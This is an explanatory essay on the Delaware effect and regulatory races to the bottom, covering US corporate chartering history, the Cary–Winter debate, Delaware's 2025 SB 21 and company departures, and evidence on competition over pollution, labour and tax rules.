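# The Delaware effect: do governments loosen rules to attract firms, and will they do so for AI?

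## Where the idea comes from and how a downward race would work

The Delaware effect is the loosening of rules by jurisdictions competing to attract or keep firms. It is named after Delaware, a small US state where most of the country's largest companies are legally registered, although few have their offices or factories there. In the usual telling, Delaware won this business by offering company managers laws that suited them, other states followed, and shareholders everywhere ended up with weaker protection. Writers have since applied the argument to pollution, labour law, tax and banking. In debates about artificial intelligence, some people use it to argue that governments should leave developers alone, because they will move if regulated, while others use it to argue for joint regulation, because governments acting separately will undercut one another. The rival claim, that strict rules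 spread from large markets, is called the "California effect".

### Incorporation and the internal affairs rule

Founders create a company by registering it with a government, which issues a charter. This is called incorporation, and in the United States the states handle it. American companies can incorporate in any state, including one where they do no business, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How State Competition for Corporate Charters Has Changed the Delaware Effect* (2017) explains. Under the internal affairs rule, the law of the state of incorporation governs disputes between a company's managers and its shareholders, wherever the company operates.

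Suppose a company has a Delaware charter, a factory in Ohio and customers in California. If its shareholders sue the directors over a merger, Delaware law decides the case. Ohio law governs the smoke from the factory, and California law governs the safety of the goods sold there (federal law also applies to both). The company would have to move its factory to escape Ohio's rule and give up customers to escape California's, but it needs only a shareholder vote and some paperwork to escape Delaware's. Loewenstein (2000), in *Delaware as Demon*, noted that Delaware's registration office was advertising a two-hour processing time. Much of the disagreement about the Delaware effect arises because some writers have in mind rules that depend on where a company is registered, while others mean rules that depend on where it makes its goods or where it sells them.

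Continental European countries long required a company to incorporate where it had its head office and most of its activity, a rule known as the "real seat" doctrine. To come under another country's law, a company generally had to dissolve, form a new company there and pay tax on reserves that had built up untaxed, according to Kubler (2005), in *A Shifting Paradigm of European Company Law?*. The drafters of European Community law knew the American model and rejected it. Kubler quotes one statement of their aim as "avoidance of the Delaware effect".

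### From New Jersey to Delaware

For much of the nineteenth century, American state legislatures limited what a company could do, how much it could borrow and how long it could exist, often to between 20 and 50 years. They also generally barred one company from owning shares in another. This frustrated the builders of the industrial trusts, who wanted a single parent company to hold the shares of former competitors. New Jersey began to let companies hold one another's shares in 1888, dropped the remaining conditions in 1893 and passed a permissive general statute in 1896. Founders could register there and do all their business elsewhere, and many did. In the first seven months of 1899, the state gained 1,336 new companies with more than $2 billion of authorised capital.

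New York tried to keep up. In 1892 its governor approved a special charter for General Electric on New Jersey's terms, arguing that the company would otherwise register in New Jersey, and the legislature revised the general law that year and again in 1901. Massachusetts followed in 1903. Delaware had by then copied the New Jersey statute and set lower fees. In 1913, after Governor Woodrow Wilson had complained that New Jersey was too free with its charters, the state's legislature tightened the law with seven statutes. Companies turned to Delaware, which has led ever since. Romano, in *The Market for Corporate Law*, observes that no other federal system has produced an equivalent.

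The classic account of these years is Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *Liggett v. Lee* (1933), in which the US Supreme Court struck down part of a Florida tax on chain stores. Brandeis reviewed the history of corporate charters to show that states had once restricted companies tightly. He argued that the industrial states gave up their limits because companies that disliked them could register elsewhere, and smaller states were eager for the fees, not because they had decided the limits were bad. "The race was one not of diligence but of laxity," he wrote. The complaint was already old by then. *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (Swire 1996) quotes a writer who in 1904 deplored the slide of state legislation "toward the lowest level of lax regulation".

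Even at the height of the race, though, a state could lose business by being too lax. Brandeis's own footnotes describe how Arizona and South Dakota went further than any other state, charging no annual tax, and attracted many dubious ventures. Investors grew wary of companies chartered there, and founders then avoided both states. *The Equilibrium Content of Corporate Federalism* places the radical change in company law in the late nineteenth century and argues that its basic outline changed little in the twentieth. On that reading, the race lasted two or three decades, after which Delaware mostly defended a position it had already won.

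### Cary's argument

The modern debate dates from 1974, when William Cary published "Federalism and Corporate Law" in the *Yale Law Journal*. Cary, a Columbia law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (the federal regulator of the stock market), retold the New Jersey and Delaware history and drew an argument about incentives from it.

Managers decide where a company first incorporates and whether it later moves, so a state that wants charters has to please managers. In 1971 Delaware collected $52 million of its $222 million in taxes, or 23 per cent, from franchise taxes, the annual charge a company pays to keep its charter. In January 1973 it was the legal home of 606 of the 1,505 companies on the New York Stock Exchange, about 40 per cent. Cary reasoned that a state so dependent on one line of business could not risk losing it, so its legislature and courts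 would together keep the law favourable to managers. Cary also took the interests of managers and shareholders to be opposed, so that whatever managers gained, shareholders lost. If another state offered managers something better, Delaware would match it, in what Cary called a "race for the bottom".

Most of the article's evidence comes from Delaware court decisions, which Cary compared with federal decisions that seemed to treat the two sides more evenly. He relied less on statutes, though he pointed out that Delaware let companies cover their directors' legal costs and liabilities more generously than New York did. Loewenstein objects that Cary presumed, but did not show, that generous cover hurts shareholders. The objection applies beyond this one statute. There is good evidence that Delaware courted managers, but a law that managers like could also suit shareholders. Ralph Winter, then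 a law professor, soon replied to Cary that competition would push states towards laws that investors prefer.

Cary also relied on a New Jersey law revision commission, which had warned that a protective company law would "drive corporations out of the state to more hospitable jurisdictions". Loewenstein answers that company law does not cause businesses to move, because firms decide where to operate based on labour, taxes and closeness to markets. He is right about factories and jobs, but this does little to weaken Cary's argument, which requires only that firms move their registrations.

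Cary therefore asked Congress to set minimum standards of shareholder protection for companies, regardless of where they were incorporated. Federal law would have displaced state law only where state law fell below the minimum, an arrangement called partial preemption. Others at the time wanted the federal government to charter big companies itself, but Cary did not think this was necessary. Under his proposal, states could still charter companies and compete for their business, but not by offering shareholders less protection than the federal minimum.

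Cary also wrote of a "Delaware syndrome". It is uncertain who first used the term "Delaware effect". Radaelli, in *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition*, contrasts it with the California effect of the political scientist David Vogel, whose book *Trading Up* appeared in 1995. Williams (2004), in *Globalization and the Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, uses it as a label for many scholars' warnings in the 1990s about trade and mobile capital. By 2001 the term had appeared in the title of an article on European financial services, Griffin's *The Delaware Effect*. Financial economists use the term differently, to mean a higher market value among companies with Delaware charters, as Subramanian (2004) does in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect*.

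### A race between two jurisdictions

Suppose two jurisdictions each earn 5 from the firms they host. Loosening the rules would cause each jurisdiction harm worth 3 at home, such as defrauded investors or dirty air. If both stay strict, each has 5.

Now suppose that firms care so much about the rule that a jurisdiction that loosens alone takes all of its rival's 5. It earns 10, bears 3 in harm and ends with 7, while the rival ends with nothing. If the rival loosens too, its firms return and it ends with 5 minus 3, or 2, so it also loosens. Each government does better by loosening whatever the other does, but both end with 2 when they could have had 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than an agreement would. Radaelli similarly describes the race to the bottom as a cycle that leaves every country worse off than if they had coordinated.

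The race disappears if a jurisdiction that loosens alone draws only 2 from its rival. It then earns 7, bears 3 and ends with 4, which is less than the 5 it started with. The rival has no reason to match it, because staying strict leaves the rival with 3 and matching would leave it with 2.

To state the condition generally, let *g* be the revenue that moves when one jurisdiction loosens its rules alone, and *h* the harm that jurisdiction bears at home from loosening them.

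- If the rival is strict, loosening gives 5 + *g* − *h* and staying strict gives 5.
- If the rival is loose, loosening gives 5 − *h* and staying strict gives 5 − *g*.

In both cases, a government gains from loosening exactly when *g* is greater than *h*. The original 5 cancels out, so the result depends on how much revenue would move because of this particular rule, not on how much the firms are worth in total.

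The example so far assumes that all the harm falls inside the jurisdiction. Suppose instead that 2 of the 3 units fall on people outside it. Economists call this harm to outsiders an externality. The total harm is still 3, but the government counts only the 1 unit that falls on its own people, so a gain of 2 is now enough for it to loosen the rule.

| | All 5 moves, harm of 3 at home | Only 2 moves, harm of 3 at home | Only 2 moves, harm of 1 at home and 2 outside |
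|---|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 5 each | 5 each | 5 each |
| One loosens alone | 7, rival 0 | 4, rival 3 | 6, rival 3 |
| Both loosen | 2 each | 2 each | 4 each, with 4 of harm outside |
| Result | Both loosen | Both stay strict | Both loosen |

The last column implies that if the outsiders live in neither jurisdiction, the two governments have little reason to agree to end the race. Each government loses only 1, dropping from 5 to 4, while most of the damage falls on people who have no vote in either place. That is an argument for making the rule at a level of government that includes those people, which for Cary meant Congress.

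Delaware fits this case closely. Most shareholders in its companies live in other states or abroad. If its law does favour managers at shareholders' expense, Delaware's residents bear almost none of the loss, while the state collects all of the franchise tax. The incentive is stronger because Delaware is small. It had about 550,000 people in 1970, so $52 million came to about $95 per person. For New York, with 18 million people, the same sum would have been less than $3 per person. This is probably why Brandeis's eager states were small.

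This arithmetic doesn't show that loosening does harm, because the 3 was an assumption. If a rule protects nobody and only costs firms money, *h* is zero or negative, and competition to scrap it leaves everyone better off. Swire distinguishes two ideas that "race to the bottom" combines, a "race to laxity", in which competition loosens rules, and a "race to undesirability", in which the result is worse. He points out that Cary and Winter agreed that competition loosened company law but disagreed about whether that was bad.

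### What a race needs

The example took several things for granted. Spelled out, a downward race needs four conditions:

1. Firms can move cheaply, physically or on paper.
2. The rule matters enough to firms that they move because of it.
3. Governments gain from the firms' arrival, by more than the harm that they count as their own.
4. Rival governments react by loosening in turn.

Williams takes a similar list from the political scientist Miles Kahler. It requires firms to be mobile and sensitive to differences in regulation, and governments to want such firms and respond to each other's choices. In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) reduce the list to two requirements: firms must migrate because of regulation, and governments must shape their rules to influence that migration. They survey the research on labour, the environment, corporate governance and finance, and conclude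 that both requirements are met only in rare circumstances. More often, political pressure inside each jurisdiction leads to a patchwork of rules.

Firms can move more easily under company law than in almost any other field, because they only have to move a registration. Delaware also clearly gains from attracting them. It is less clear that rival states react. New York and Massachusetts did respond around 1900, but Loewenstein argues that most modern states hardly compete for charters, because attracting business operations is worth far more to them. Loewenstein sat on the bar committee that recommended a new company code to Colorado's legislature in 1993, and saw no sign that local businesses were incorporating elsewhere because of the old one. Many of the lawyers on the committee simply wanted a modern statute.

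Firms can leave a strict jurisdiction even if no other government loosens its rules. This is regulatory arbitrage, which means moving an activity, or only its legal location, to escape a rule while still serving the same customers. Moving has to be cheap and the rule worth escaping, and one lenient jurisdiction is enough to make it possible. The strict states keep their laws while losing some of the companies those laws were meant to govern. A firm's departure is therefore evidence of arbitrage, but showing a race would also require evidence that other governments loosened their rules in response.

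## Company law: has competition for incorporations harmed shareholders?

### Winter's reply to Cary

Winter replied to Cary in *State Law, Shareholder Protection, and the Theory of the Corporation* (1977). Winter accepted Cary's account of what managers and Delaware want, but not that shareholders must lose as a result. Investors can put their money into other companies, and Winter argued that this stops a state from profiting for long from laws that let managers cheat shareholders.

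Suppose a company earns $10 a share each year and investors pay $100 for the share. If the law let managers divert $1 of those earnings, investors who understood the law would pay only about $90. The rest of Winter's argument depends on this step, which requires someone in the market who can estimate how a legal rule affects a share's value. Large funds can probably do this, at least for the most important rules.

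A lower share price makes capital more expensive. To raise $90 million, the company has to sell a million shares instead of 900,000, while competitors incorporated in states with better company law can raise money more cheaply. Founders taking a young company public lose money immediately, because they own shares that are now worth less. A mature company that pays for its investments out of profits may not sell new shares for decades, so the pressure on its managers is much weaker.

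For those companies, Winter relied on takeovers. A bidder could buy the company at $90 a share, dismiss the managers, move the charter to a state with better laws and own shares worth $100 each. Managers who wanted to keep their jobs would therefore look for laws that investors liked, and states that wanted fees would have to write them. The result would be a race to the top, in which competition improves the rules for shareholders.

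Roberta Romano added that Delaware's dependence on franchise taxes, which Cary had seen as the source of the trouble, acts as a kind of bond for the state's good behaviour. A state that earns so much from charters has the most to lose if companies stop trusting its law. Delaware has also built up a specialised court and a large body of precedent, which would be worth little if the companies left. Romano also cited event studies, which compare share prices around an announcement with the prices expected without it. When companies announced a move to Delaware, their shares generally rose or barely changed. This is evidence against Cary's view, but it is weaker than it first appears because companies often moved just before a merger or a string of acquisitions, and investors were reacting to those plans too.

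### Where the market's discipline is weak

Lucian Bebchuk argued in *Federalism and the Corporation* (1992) that Winter's mechanism works for rules in which managers have little personal stake, such as the procedure for calling a meeting. He argued that it fails when a rule moves a lot of money from shareholders to managers but has only a small effect on the value of the whole company.

A chief executive can prefer a state with lax rules even if the share price fully reflects the harm from those rules. Suppose the chief executive owns 1 per cent of a company worth $3 billion, and a lax rule lets them gain $10 million from a deal that costs the company $30 million. The share price falls by 1 per cent, so the chief executive's own shares lose only $300,000. No bidder will buy the company to reverse that loss, because bidders commonly pay a premium of 20 per cent or more and would recover only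 1 per cent.

Takeover law is the hardest case for Winter's argument, because a law that blocks takeovers also removes the threat that was supposed to discipline managers. Many states passed such laws in the 1980s. Delaware's, from 1988, generally makes a bidder who buys 15 per cent of a company without the board's consent wait three years before merging with it. Romano conceded that these statutes fit the race-to-the-top theory poorly, but attributed many of them to lobbying by a local company that feared a bid, rather than to competition for charters. Bebchuk and Alma Cohen later found that states with more of these statutes kept more of their local companies' incorporations, which suggests that managers valued the protection.

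State antitakeover statutes may not have done much damage. Baker's study, first circulated as *Do State Antitakeover Provisions Matter?*, found little evidence that they changed corporate outcomes. The statutes may have added little because boards could already fend off bidders with a "poison pill", a plan to issue cheap new shares to other shareholders if a hostile buyer gets too large a stake.

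### Are Delaware companies worth more?

If Winter was right, companies with Delaware charters should be worth more than similar companies chartered elsewhere. Robert Daines tested this in *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001), using exchange-traded American companies from 1981 to 1996. He measured value by Tobin's Q, the market value of a company divided by the cost of replacing its assets. After adjusting for size, industry, profitability and other differences, he found that Delaware companies were worth up to 5 per cent more. They were also more likely to receive takeover bids, which may explain part of the premium.

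Subramanian then extended the period to 2002 and separated companies by size. Small Delaware companies showed a premium between 1991 and 1996 but not afterwards. Larger ones, which made up 98 per cent of the sample by size, showed none in any year from 1991. The premium's disappearance removes one argument that Delaware law helps shareholders, but it doesn't show that the law hurts them. Financial economists call this premium "the Delaware effect", but its disappearance is not evidence about whether states loosen their laws to attract companies. Both studies also compare companies that chose their state, and founders who pick Delaware may differ from those who stay at home in ways that the studies cannot control for.

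Averages may also hide opposite effects. Grinstein and Rossi (2014), in *Good Monitoring, Bad Monitoring*, studied a landmark ruling in which the Delaware Supreme Court held directors personally liable for breaching their duties. Over three days, slow-growing Delaware companies did 1 per cent better than matched companies elsewhere, while fast-growing ones did 1 per cent worse. Stricter courts seem to have helped shareholders where managers were holding idle cash and hurt them where managers needed to take risks.

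### Did other states compete at all?

Cary and Winter assumed that states compete for incorporations. In *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law* (2002), Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar found almost no such competition. Most states charged public companies small fees for a charter, or taxed them on business done in the state regardless of where they were incorporated, so attracting another charter brought in almost no revenue. No other state had built a court comparable to Delaware's.

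Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Vigorous Race or Leisurely Walk*. Companies that incorporated outside their home state overwhelmingly chose Delaware, and its lead in precedent and judicial experience was very hard for a newcomer to copy. Delaware therefore had less reason to please anyone, which weakens both Winter's argument that competition produces good law and Cary's view that Delaware cannot risk falling behind other states. This description was fair for about two decades, until several large companies left Delaware.

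### The Tesla ruling and Senate Bill 21

On 30 January 2024 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, cancelled Tesla's pay award of about $56 billion to its chief executive, Elon Musk. Delaware judges normally defer to directors under the "business judgment rule", but they are much stricter about deals between a company and a shareholder who controls it. Unless the deal was properly approved in advance, the controller must prove that both the process and the price were fair, a test known as "entire fairness". Musk owned about 22 per cent of Tesla's shares, but the judge found that this stake and his other influence together gave him control of the company for the purposes of the award.

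Two more rulings that year worried controlling shareholders. In February the Court of Chancery applied entire fairness review to the travel company TripAdvisor's plan to move its charter to Nevada, so a controlled company could face a costly lawsuit for leaving Delaware. In *Match*, the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that any conflicted deal with a controller needed approval from both independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders to avoid entire fairness review.

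Musk urged companies to avoid Delaware, and Tesla's shareholders voted in June 2024 to move to Texas. Dropbox and the advertising company Trade Desk went to Nevada. On 4 February 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the TripAdvisor ruling and held that judges should defer to a board's decision to leave, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Is “DExit” real?* (2026) recounts. Leaving Delaware had just become easier when, less than two weeks later, legislators introduced Senate Bill 21 (SB 21). The governor signed it on 25 March. Khoo and Tallarita (2025), in *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform*, and Pacces (2026), in *What Europe Can Learn from the Law & Economics of Delaware SB 21*, describe four main changes:

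- Most deals with a controller now need only one of the two approvals. Deals that buy out the other shareholders and take the company private still need both.
- Nobody with less than a third of the votes counts as a controller under the new rules. Musk's stake in Tesla would have fallen short.
- If directors meet the stock exchange's test of independence, courts presume that they are disinterested, and a plaintiff needs "substantial and particularized facts" to show otherwise.
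- Shareholders have a narrower right to inspect company records, which is how they often gather evidence before suing.

Texas and Nevada changed their laws within months. On 14 May 2025 the governor of Texas signed a statute that lets public companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3 per cent, that shareholders must own to sue on the company's behalf, according to SMU Corporate Governance Initiative's *Texas Corporate Law*. In a company worth $100 billion, a plaintiff could need $3 billion of shares, alone or with other shareholders. The statute also wrote the business judgment rule into Texas law, and the state had opened a specialised business court in September 2024. Nevada narrowed the duties of controlling shareholders in a bill that SMU Corporate Governance Initiative's *The 2024–2026 state corporate-statute reform cycle* (2026) discusses alongside Delaware's SB 21.

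A shareholder of Clearway Energy challenged SB 21 under Delaware's constitution. They argued that legislators had taken away the Court of Chancery's historic power to grant remedies and had extinguished an existing claim, since the law covered past deals unless someone had sued over them by 17 February 2025. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments in *Rutledge v. Clearway* on 27 February 2026. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026), the court reasoned that shareholders could still bring their claims, though judges would review them under a different standard. Courts can also still decide whether a company really met the conditions for protection. Pacces considers this an important safeguard, because a committee that looks independent on paper may have done whatever the controller wanted.

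By then the original dispute had ended in Musk's favour. In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the cancellation of his pay award and ordered $1 in damages instead.

### How many companies have left

The number of companies leaving Delaware depends on which companies are counted. Jetley and Mulford (2025), in *DExit*, counted public companies worth more than $250 million. Delaware had a net gain of four in 2022 and 2023. From January 2024 to June 2025, 16 left and five arrived. Ten of the 16 had a shareholder with at least a third of the votes. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* (2026), their update, counts 33 departures and still five arrivals by 1 July 2026. About 17 companies therefore left in the year after June 2025, when SB 21 was already in force, compared with 16 in the previous 18 months.

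Other tallies include smaller companies, announced moves that are not yet complete, and moves from states other than Delaware. *The Race for Corporate America* (Anderson, 2026) reports 29 announced moves to Texas and Nevada by the middle of 2026, against 36 in all of 2025. Dell moved to Texas from Delaware, but ExxonMobil moved there from New Jersey. A count limited to corporations can also miss large businesses. Energy Transfer and three related businesses, none of them legally a corporation, took $89 billion of equity from Delaware to Texas, according to LexBlog's *July Reincorporation Update* (2026).

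Delaware's share of new listings depends just as much on which companies are counted. Among companies worth more than $250 million and incorporated in the United States, Analysis Group found that Delaware's share fell to 77 per cent in 2025 and recovered to 87 per cent in the first half of 2026. *DExit: Evidence from 2025 IPOs* (2026) reports figures from the investment bank Houlihan Lokey that put Delaware at just under 62 per cent in 2025 and Nevada at nearly 17 per cent. For the first half of 2026, *IPOs: Midyear Trends* (Jenkins 2026) gives a count by the law professor Benjamin Edwards that puts Delaware at 67 per cent. Including SPACs, shell companies that raise money first and then look for a business to buy, lowers that figure to 28 per cent, because most of them incorporate in the Cayman Islands. Comparing Houlihan Lokey's 62 per cent for 2025 with Analysis Group's 87 per cent for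 2026 would overstate Delaware's recovery, because most of the difference comes from the change of sample. By money raised, Texas came first in the first half of 2026, almost entirely because of SpaceX, another Musk company.

Private companies provide about two thirds of Delaware's income from charters, and they have not left in large numbers. *An Update on DExit, from the Corporate Census* (Verstein, 2026) found that founders formed about 30 per cent more Delaware corporations in 2025 than in 2024, while the national total stayed flat. Verstein does not attribute the rise to SB 21, which legislators announced after the rise had begun.

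### How share prices reacted to SB 21

Khoo and Tallarita compared the 1,000 largest companies incorporated in Delaware with the 1,000 largest incorporated elsewhere, focusing on 18 February 2025, the first trading day after legislators published SB 21. After controls for size, profitability, debt and other characteristics, Delaware companies did about 1.4 per cent worse, a loss of roughly $700 billion. The pattern within Delaware is more telling, because shares fell further at the companies where SB 21 gave insiders the most new freedom. Companies in which one voting block exceeded 15 per cent fell by about 1.6 percentage points more than other Delaware companies, and those with dual-class shares, which give founders extra votes, fell by about 2.4 points more. Khoo and Tallarita also found little or no reaction to *Match*, the ruling that SB 21 overturned, so investors do not seem to have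 regarded the stricter rule as a burden.

*Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in April 2025 by the economists Tiago Duarte-Silva and Aaron Dolgoff, found that Delaware companies in the S&P 500 did no better or worse than the others between the bill's introduction and its signing. The comparison gave each company equal weight. Dual-class companies did not stand out either.

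The two results conflict less than they seem to. The April comparison covers only very large companies, fewer of which have a controlling shareholder, and does not adjust for industry, size or exposure to market swings. It also spans more than five weeks, during which much other news moved prices. Suppose individual companies' returns over such a period typically vary by 9 percentage points around their average. With about 340 Delaware companies and 160 others, the gap between the two groups' averages would have to exceed about 1.7 points for a standard test to distinguish it from chance, so a real loss of 1.4 per cent could easily go undetected. Duarte-Silva and Dolgoff call their analysis simple and note that it lacks the usual controls.

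Khoo and Tallarita have the better design, but their result is also open to doubt. American shares began a sharp fall that same week, led by technology companies, and many dual-class companies are in technology. The study's controls should remove most of this effect, though perhaps not all. Pacces also points out that some of the losses reversed after the state bar association proposed amendments clarifying the role of the courts. On that reading, investors were partly reacting to uncertainty about how judges would apply the bill. Khoo and Tallarita's data on fund holdings support their interpretation, because actively managed funds cut their holdings of Delaware companies relative to index funds, especially where control was concentrated.

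Evidence from the departures is weaker still. The SMU Corporate Governance Initiative's *Cross-firm Empirical Evidence* (2026) found an average one-day change of −0.22 per cent when 47 companies announced a move, which is indistinguishable from zero. The sample was too small to detect an effect below about 1.1 percentage points, and many of the dates were still unverified.

### Cary's argument after SB 21

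The episode strongly supports Cary's claim that Delaware changes its law to keep companies. *The New Political Economy of Delaware Corporate Lawmaking* (Kahan and Rock, 2025) collects statements from the politicians involved. One legislator warned that companies were already asking their shareholders to vote on leaving, which created "an urgency to protect the state of Delaware". Legislators also bypassed the state bar committee that normally drafts such changes. Hamdani and Kastiel (2026) found that Delaware's legislature has repeatedly answered unwelcome court rulings with new statutes since 1967.

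Cary was less right about who threatens to leave. He thought it was managers in general, but Kahan and Rock attribute the pressure to the spread of dual-class companies, whose founders can make a credible threat because they can outvote everyone else. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase moved to Texas on the written consent of its controlling shareholder, without a meeting. Where ownership is dispersed, managers have to win a vote, and they sometimes lose. In *The State of US Reincorporations*, Nolledo, Wenger and Wendt (2026) counted four failed proposals in the second half of 2025, all for moves to Nevada. They also found that only 29 per cent of that period's moves involved a large or controlling shareholder, down from 55 per cent earlier in the year, and that half of the companies complained about Delaware's taxes and fees. Some companies are evidently leaving to save money, which has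 little to do with lax law.

Rival states did loosen their laws, as a race to the bottom requires, but fees were hardly the reason. TripAdvisor paid Delaware $250,725 for 2022 and expected to pay Nevada $1,725 a year. A thousand such companies would bring Nevada less than $2 million. Kahan and Kamar were therefore right about the revenue, but states had other reasons to compete. Texas hopes that companies that incorporate there will also bring offices and jobs, according to a lawyer whom Anderson interviewed. Lund and Talley (2025), in *Should Corporate Law Go Private?*, suggest that states offer different corporate law to different kinds of company. If so, controlled companies may move to Texas and Nevada while others stay in Delaware, without every state dropping to the same low standard. SB 21 doesn't fit this explanation well, because it loosened Delaware's rules for the controlled companies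 that stayed.

No one has proved that shareholders lose, the step that matters most to Cary's conclusion. The best evidence is Khoo and Tallarita's study, but it covers only one bill over a short period. Pacces replies that if SB 21 had badly weakened protection, investors would pay less for new Delaware companies and founders would register elsewhere, which they have not done. This repeats Winter's argument and has the same gap. Founders who plan to keep control may accept a slightly lower price for their shares in return for more freedom later. As Pacces concedes, there may also be no state with stronger protection for them to choose.

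A state's politics can also push its law the other way. Texas elected a Democratic governor, Gina Hinojosa, in November 2026. *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026), a Bloomberg opinion column in Newsday, predicts that the state's rules will become less friendly to insiders. If Texas tightens them, companies that moved there for the law will have to decide whether to move again.

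## Pollution, labour, tax and product rules: when standards fall and when they rise

Pollution limits, labour laws and corporate taxes depend on where a company produces. To escape them, it has to move its factory, its jobs or its profits, or at least report its profits elsewhere. That is usually harder than changing where it is registered, so a race to weaken these rules should be less common.

People who say governments are in a race to the bottom may mean that firms move to places with weaker rules, that governments react to each other's rules, or that standards are falling. Any of these can be true without the others.

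### Pollution

Firms respond to pollution rules. From the 1970s, factories in American counties where air pollution exceeded federal limits faced stricter regulation than factories in cleaner counties. The economist Michael Greenstone found in 2002 that the strictly regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries, relative to the others, between 1972 and 1987. Some of those jobs moved, and others disappeared or were never created. The difference in regulation came from a federal law based on air quality, not from states loosening their rules to attract firms.

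States also react to each other. They do much of the enforcement of federal pollution law, so a state can make itself more attractive to firms by inspecting and fining less, without changing a statute. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, examined how states enforced federal air, water and hazardous waste rules each year from 1985 to 2000, and found that their enforcement was influenced by that of the states they compete with for investment. In a race to the bottom, a state would ease off when its rivals are laxer but not respond when they are stricter, since stricter rivals are unlikely to draw its factories away. Konisky did not find this asymmetry, so states may simply have been copying one another in both directions.

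There is better evidence of a race in state legislation. Many states have passed "no more stringent" laws, which stop their environmental agencies from setting tighter limits than federal law requires. *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?* (Woods 2021) uses differences in when states adopted these laws and how much the laws covered to show that economic competition between states helped to spread them. This is compatible with Konisky's result, because a state can pass such a law without cutting inspections. Competing states still could not go below the federal minimum, and American emissions of the main air pollutants fell by more than 70 per cent between 1970 and 2020.

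### Labour standards

Two careful studies of labour standards disagree. In one of them, *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, Davies and Vadlamannati (2013) followed 135 countries for 17 years and found that when standards fell elsewhere, a country's own standards tended to fall too. The link was stronger for enforcement than for laws, so a government may keep a legal right to strike but ignore employers who violate it. The link was strongest among developing countries whose standards were already weak.

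The effect was modest. In an earlier version with a different sample, *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (2011), Davies and Vadlamannati estimated that a one-standard-deviation decline in other countries' standards led a country to lower its own by 3.8 per cent. Their index covers the rights to organise, bargain and strike, but not wages or working conditions. They note that economists disagree about whether weak labour standards attract investment, and that a race could start anyway if politicians believe they do.

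The result depends heavily on which countries count as "elsewhere". The 2011 version gave larger economies more weight, so every country was compared with nearly the same average. That average fell during the period, so a worldwide decline with some other cause could look like countries reacting to each other. Davies and Vadlamannati reply that a shared trend would not explain their results, because laws and enforcement both declined but they found a reaction mainly in enforcement.

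Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, instead compared each country with its export rivals. They gave more weight to rivals that sold similar products and to larger exporters, so China's standards could count far more in Cambodia's comparison than Cambodia's did in China's. They then kept only the cases in which rivals' standards had worsened, because the race-to-the-bottom hypothesis doesn't cover how countries respond when rivals' standards improve.

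They found no race in either of their two samples. The estimated effect was 0.004 (standard error 0.025) across 137 countries from 1985 to 2002, and −0.025 (standard error 0.060) across 144 countries from 1994 to 2010. Both estimates are indistinguishable from zero, and the second has the opposite sign from the one a race would produce. They also found no evidence of "regulatory chill", in which competition stops governments from raising standards they would otherwise have raised.

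This is good evidence that competition between exporters did not cause a race to the bottom. It is weaker evidence about competition for foreign investment, which Davies and Vadlamannati studied, and Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi state that their result may not extend to it. A government could ignore rival exporters and still be lenient with a manufacturer that is choosing between two countries. Labour standards fell in many countries over these years, but how much of the fall was due to competition remains uncertain.

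### Revesz's defence of competition

Even if competition does weaken pollution rules, people may not be worse off. The law professor Richard Revesz argued this in 1992 in "Rehabilitating Interstate Competition", which compared states to sellers in a market. States sell firms the right to operate there, and following the state's pollution rules is part of what firms give in return. States whose residents care more about jobs than clean air will set looser rules.

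Suppose a rule costs a factory $6 million a year and prevents $4 million of harm to its neighbours. If the state drops the rule to attract the factory, the firm and the residents together gain $2 million. If the rule instead prevents $8 million of harm, the state does better to keep it and offer the factory a $6 million tax cut. Revesz also argued that a federal minimum would not stop states from competing, because they would compete on taxes or worker safety instead. He accepted that pollution crossing state lines was a separate reason for federal law.

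The argument holds only if the state can afford the tax cut. The economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, whose 1988 model Revesz used, showed that communities which rely on taxing capital will make their pollution limits too lax, because each new factory also brings in revenue. The argument also assumes that the government gives proper weight to the harm from pollution, but a factory owner with millions at stake will usually lobby harder than thousands of neighbours who each lose a little. Swire, replying to Revesz and others in 1996, argued that competition between states would probably lead to serious failures if Congress repealed the federal minimums.

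Revesz was right that competition can shift from one kind of rule to another. Corporate tax is a good example.

### Corporate tax

A company can move its profits to another country much more easily than its factories, and almost as easily as it can change its registration. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year in a country that taxes profits at 30 per cent. It transfers its patents to a subsidiary in a country with a 10 per cent rate, and the subsidiary charges it $60 million a year to use them. The company saves $12 million a year in tax without moving its factory.

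In *Do countries compete over corporate tax rates?*, Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2008) conclude that governments compete for both profits and factories. They used data from 21 rich countries between 1982 and 1999 to study the headline tax rate, which matters most for where a company reports its profits, and the effective rate on an additional investment, which matters for where it builds. Governments reacted to each other on both rates, but only if their countries had no controls on moving capital abroad, which makes this evidence more convincing than the labour evidence. In the paper's model, lifting those controls explains almost all of the fall in tax rates that competition would produce.

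Later work mostly agrees. In *Corporate tax competition*, Heimberger (2021) combined 604 estimates from 33 studies and found evidence of competition, although the results depend on which countries a study treats as rivals. In *What do we know about corporate tax competition?*, Devereux and Loretz (2012) found the strongest evidence in the European Union, where small countries seem to have led the cuts in tax rates. This fits the earlier point about Delaware's size. But Devereux and Loretz warn against concluding that taxes are now too low, since nobody knows what rates governments would have chosen without competition. The simplest models predict that rates will fall to zero, which has not happened.

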